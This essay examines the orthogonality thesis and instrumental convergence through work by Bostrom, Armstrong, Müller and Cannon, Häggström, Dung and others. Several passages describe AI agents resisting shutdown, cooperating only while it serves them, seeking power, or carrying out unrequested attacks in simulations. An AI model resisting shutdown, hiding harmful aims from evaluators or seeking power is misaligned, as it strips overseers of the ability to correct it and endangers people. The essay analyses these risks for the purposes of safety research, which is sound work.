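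For AI at the human level, Armstrong points to the variety of human motives, which have produced saints, serial killers and people who eat parts of themselves. People also work hard towards goals they don't share, for a salary or at gunpoint. A programmer could combine the roles of employer and employee in one system, with a simple part that measures progress towards a goal G and an intelligent part that wants the reward.

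He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. A human-level AI with goal G could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, and choose the one that would best achieve G. The pair would be a superintelligent system with goal G, so anyone who denies the thesis must also deny that oracles are possible.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If the human-level AI has to think of the plans itself, it and the oracle will together judge plans extremely well but may never come up with a brilliant one. If the oracle proposes the plans, it must already be able to plan for any goal, which is close to the point in dispute. Still, people often plan for goals they don't share. A detective can work out how a burglar would enter a house, and it would be odd if a far more intelligent system couldn't plan for goals it doesn't share.

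Armstrong accepts that his arguments don't prove the thesis for AI that people could build. For those systems, he defends the more modest claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little.

### Exceptions

Bostrom includes the words "more or less" in the thesis to allow for exceptions. He notes that a very simple agent may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

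Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be less efficient or to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. He also excludes goals too complex to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly pursue it.

He adds that his claim is about which agents can exist, not how they change. An intelligent agent with goal G may be possible even if most agents that start with G lose it as they become more intelligent.

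### Final goals and behavioural tendencies

Bostrom's "intelligence" is fairly close to a cognitive ability, although he pictures it as a single scale, while tests such as ADeLe measure many abilities separately. Final goals are much less like personality traits. Chess programs A and B both aim to win, but A plays far more gambits. A programmer could make C, which aims to lose, play gambits as often as A without changing its goal. A program's goal and its style can therefore vary independently. The same is true of people, since two equally cautious investors may be saving for different things, such as a yacht and a children's hospital.

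A final goal isn't a propensity either, since safety evaluators define propensities by behaviour, and the same goal can lead to opposite behaviour in different situations. Bostrom describes an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It will cooperate with people as long as that gets it more decimals, but its behaviour would change at once if it expected to calculate more by destroying them. An evaluator who tested it only while cooperation was useful to it would record a harmful-action rate of zero, the same as for an agent that cared about people.

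A wider range of situations would give better evidence. Armstrong suggests that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so an agent that always ends up making ice cream probably has ice cream among its goals. But this test also depends on ability, because an agent that wanted ice cream but couldn't work a freezer would fail it.

### Possible combinations and likely ones

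A strong correlation between intelligence and good goals among real AI systems wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because rare combinations, such as high intelligence with bad goals, would still be possible. Similarly, height and weight are strongly correlated, but a man can be two metres tall and weigh 60 kilograms.

A correlation of zero wouldn't prove the thesis either. Today's language models are trained in much the same way, so they may occupy only a small region of Bostrom's graph. Goals and intelligence could be unrelated within that region even if many combinations outside it were impossible.

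*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) found that modern language models agreed closely with people and very little with the machines in science fiction. It concluded that the data appeared to challenge "the reality of the orthogonality thesis". They can't, because the thesis allows intelligent systems to have good goals. The paper also concluded that an AI is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips by misunderstanding an instruction. Data about real models can support that kind of conclusion, though a model's answers are better evidence that it understands what people want than that it shares their goals.

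People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that writers defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then rely on a stronger one about how likely it is. The complaint has some basis in Bostrom's paper, which says that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That may be true, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to believe it. Bostrom's claim was more plausible in 2012, when many people imagined programmers writing an AI's goal by hand. It is far from obvious that a developer could more easily get a model trained on human writing to care only about counting sand than to have human-like values.

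The same confusion can affect arguments about people. Armstrong lists scientists with very different morals, from Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. In a summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Both can be right, because Armstrong's list shows that high intelligence can accompany terrible aims, while Aaronson is talking about how often it does.

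If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence can't guarantee that an AI will behave well, so we need some other reason to expect it to. This undermines an unspoken assumption that Myers and Everett describe in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, that a better-performing AI will also be safer and more moral. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three possible reasons: good behaviour might benefit the AI, the AI might have lasting benevolent dispositions, or the AI might value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient, or unlikely to arise unless someone designed the AI that way.

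### Instrumental convergence

Agents with very different final goals may still share many instrumental goals, which are goals they pursue as a means to something else. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that counts sand and one that makes paperclips can both do more if they stay switched on, keep their present goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources.

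Convergence can make a propensity depend on intelligence even when final goals don't. Suppose a hundred weak agents and a hundred strong ones have the same mixture of final goals, and a planned shutdown would interrupt all their work. Five of the weak agents and 80 of the strong ones work out how to prevent the shutdown, and all 85 do so. An evaluator would find a strong relationship between ability and the propensity to resist shutdown, and might wrongly conclude that the more intelligent agents had worse goals.

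The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about the idea before Bostrom, called such tendencies "drives" and defined them as those that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. This is close to what evaluators mean by a default propensity. Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. He notes that most people file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

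The difference matters when an evaluator tries to predict behaviour in a new situation. One agent might resist shutdown because it values its survival, and another because it has work to finish. If a copy could take over the work, the agent that cared only about the work would have no reason to resist, but the one that valued its own survival might resist as strongly as before.

Bostrom also describes several exceptions to convergence. An agent might deliberately change its final goals, for example to make itself care about keeping promises so that others will trust it. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own. His example of an animal that stops needing much intelligence is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. Only some goals therefore give an agent a reason to become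 more intelligent, so intelligence and final goals could end up correlated among agents that can improve themselves, even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

### How much does convergence predict?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the idea more precise by treating an agent's goals as random. He represents them as a utility function, which gives every final outcome a number for how much the agent values it. To capture complete ignorance about the goals, he assumes that every outcome is equally likely to get a high number.

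Suppose an agent can reach only one outcome if it is switched off, but can choose between three others if it stays on. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it prefers to stay on is 3/4. If staying on offered nine outcomes, the chance would be 9/10. In this simple case, having more options is useful for most goals, though not all.

But Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options unless we know something about the agent's goals. If one option brings money and another brings information, the more useful one may depend on what the agent wants. He concludes that convergence contains at least some truth but may predict little, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The random goals also represent ignorance of what the agent wants, but a developer usually knows something about what its own training rewarded.

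Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to an earlier step. Bostrom goes from saying that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals to saying that the agent will probably pursue them. Thorstad observes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that power-seeking AI would be catastrophic must show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that the leading arguments don't show this.

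He grants that training can produce the wrong goal. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he thinks such errors become rarer and narrower as systems learn from more varied situations. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave moral reasons.

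This conversation is weak evidence, because GPT-4o was describing what it would do, and language models predict their own conduct poorly. AISI's simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks that nobody had requested, are better evidence of how a capable model behaves when a harmful method is available. They count against assuming that moral understanding keeps a model within its instructions. However, an attack in a simulation is very far from an attempt to disempower humanity, so the simulations don't refute Thorstad's main point.

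### Müller and Cannon's objection

Other critics accept the orthogonality thesis, on one reading of it, but deny that it can do its job in the argument about AI risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
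3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises. In the claim about control, it means general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as far better than people in virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid, because its conclusion follows only if both premises use the word in the same sense.

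The obvious remedy is to use one meaning throughout, but they think this makes one of the premises doubtful:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Superintelligent AI would escape control | Any level can go with any goals |
|---|---|---|
| General in both premises | True | Doubtful: a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them |
| Instrumental in both premises | Doubtful: the system might never look beyond its task | True |

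A program that is superhuman at Go has plenty of instrumental intelligence but considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this widening the frame. They compare it to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, and a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. It seems arbitrary to them to suppose that the program could think about electricity and bribes but couldn't think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

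They see four possible answers: an intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, might be able to but never do it, might reflect on them but never revise them, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who expects a superintelligence to be different needs new arguments.

### Able to reflect, but not moved to revise

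Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives such an argument. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since the definition requires it. But suppose an AI that wants paperclips asks whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it usually keeps its goal. It would have good reason to switch if, for example, a more powerful AI promised to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found otherwise.

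Häggström therefore thinks that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Thinking about electricity, bribes and even one's own goals can serve the goal one already has. He also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A Go program could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" to the program, it will conclude that killing everyone isn't bad, and more intelligence won't change that conclusion.

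In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) replies in terms very close to the distinction between ability and tendency. He points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. On Dung's reading, a superintelligence could be perfectly able to question its final goals and simply have no wish to.

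Dung doesn't apply this to each of Müller and Cannon's four answers, but it is easy to do. Only the answer that an agent is *unable* to reflect concerns an ability. The other three concern dispositions, because they describe what the agent would do with that ability. Bostrom defines superintelligence by cognitive performance, which leaves those dispositions open. Müller and Cannon are right that people can and do revise their goals, but this shows only that the ability and the disposition can occur together, not that every agent with the ability must have the disposition.

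Müller and Cannon could answer that general intelligence includes being moved by good reasons, not just being able to recite them. A doctor who can explain why smoking is harmful but still smokes heavily is, in one sense, not thinking well. The orthogonality thesis is false of intelligence defined this way. Bostrom could call being moved by good reasons "rationality" and ask whether a system without it could still escape human control. The disagreement would then be about how much power a system can gain without being moved by moral reasons. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, though they don't regard this as a risk from superintelligence.

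*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws a similar line between intelligence, which it treats as pursuing a given goal efficiently, and wisdom, which it treats as questioning whether to pursue the goal at all. The paper supports this distinction partly by appealing to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which it argues would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. This argument won't persuade anyone who already doubts the thesis, but it does suggest that developers who want an AI to question its goals have to build this in rather than wait for it to appear.

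The distinction is also hard to apply when a system's design never lets it try to revise its goals. On the conditional analysis, an agent can revise its goals if it would succeed when it tried. Müller and Cannon note that agents like AIXI have no room for revising their reward functions. Such an agent might be able to judge that its goal is worthless, but it is unclear whether it is unable to change the goal or just never motivated to. An evaluator could more easily test how well it judges goals, which is an ability in the ordinary sense.

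Human behaviour is also a problem for the defenders, because people often seem to change their deepest aims. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This makes human goals look much more stable, but it also makes claims about final goals harder to test. Häggström's view is hard to test for a similar reason. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip-maker couldn't recognise a worthier goal and adopt it, Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply paperclips. On that answer, no change of goal could count against his view, and he admits that his reasoning here is somewhat circular.

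### If there are moral facts

The circularity matters most if morality is objective. Häggström accepts that a superintelligence might abandon paperclips for something better if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and he doubts that all of them are true.

According to a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent favour internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. If so, multiplying the two figures would overestimate how many specialists hold both views.

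He also argues that internalism wouldn't help. Internalists accept that a professor could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to act, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people think. They could likewise say that a superintelligence isn't making a genuine moral judgement if it says "killing is wrong" while turning people into paperclips, but it would still be killing people.

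This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to derive safety from the definition of a moral judgement. It is less effective against a realist who thinks that understanding moral facts changes what an agent wants, as tasting a food can change whether someone wants to eat it. Bostrom answers that an agent might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still be excellent at planning. To rebut this, the realist would have to show that excellent planning requires the same faculty.

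An objective morality might not protect people even if a superintelligence obeyed it. Häggström notes that if the true morality required maximising pleasure, the superintelligence might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

He also describes a middle position, which he credits to Armstrong: there might be a limited number of stable goals, and a superintelligence's starting point would determine which one it settles on. The orthogonality thesis suggests that it could settle on almost any goal, while the hopeful version of moral realism suggests that it would settle on only one. Under the middle position, developers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they could still choose a starting point that leads to a good goal.

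### Does learning require particular goals?

Dung thinks that to undermine the thesis, critics would instead have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, gives some reason for doubt. Developers can use the same method with almost any reward, provided the system receives it often enough to learn. Game-playing programs sometimes become extremely good at collecting points in ways that make no sense as play, such as moving in circles forever, so their skill doesn't depend on having a sensible goal. But games are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether so many different rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. He adds that the final goal of a system trained in other ways is harder to identify, which makes the thesis difficult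 to apply to it.

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, among other evidence. If he is right, a developer couldn't easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung notes that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an immoral superintelligence could be possible but very unlikely. It would still weaken the argument for AI risk. Dung replies that sensitivity to moral considerations is still an ability, and a system could use it without caring about morality.

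*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a reasonable account of animals, but it is less clear that it applies to a trained model, which doesn't have to find food, although it learns from the writing of people who do. Even if a system needs some values in order to learn, those values may not be good. Lions and zebras both learn what matters to their survival, for example, but what is good for a lion can be very bad for a zebra.
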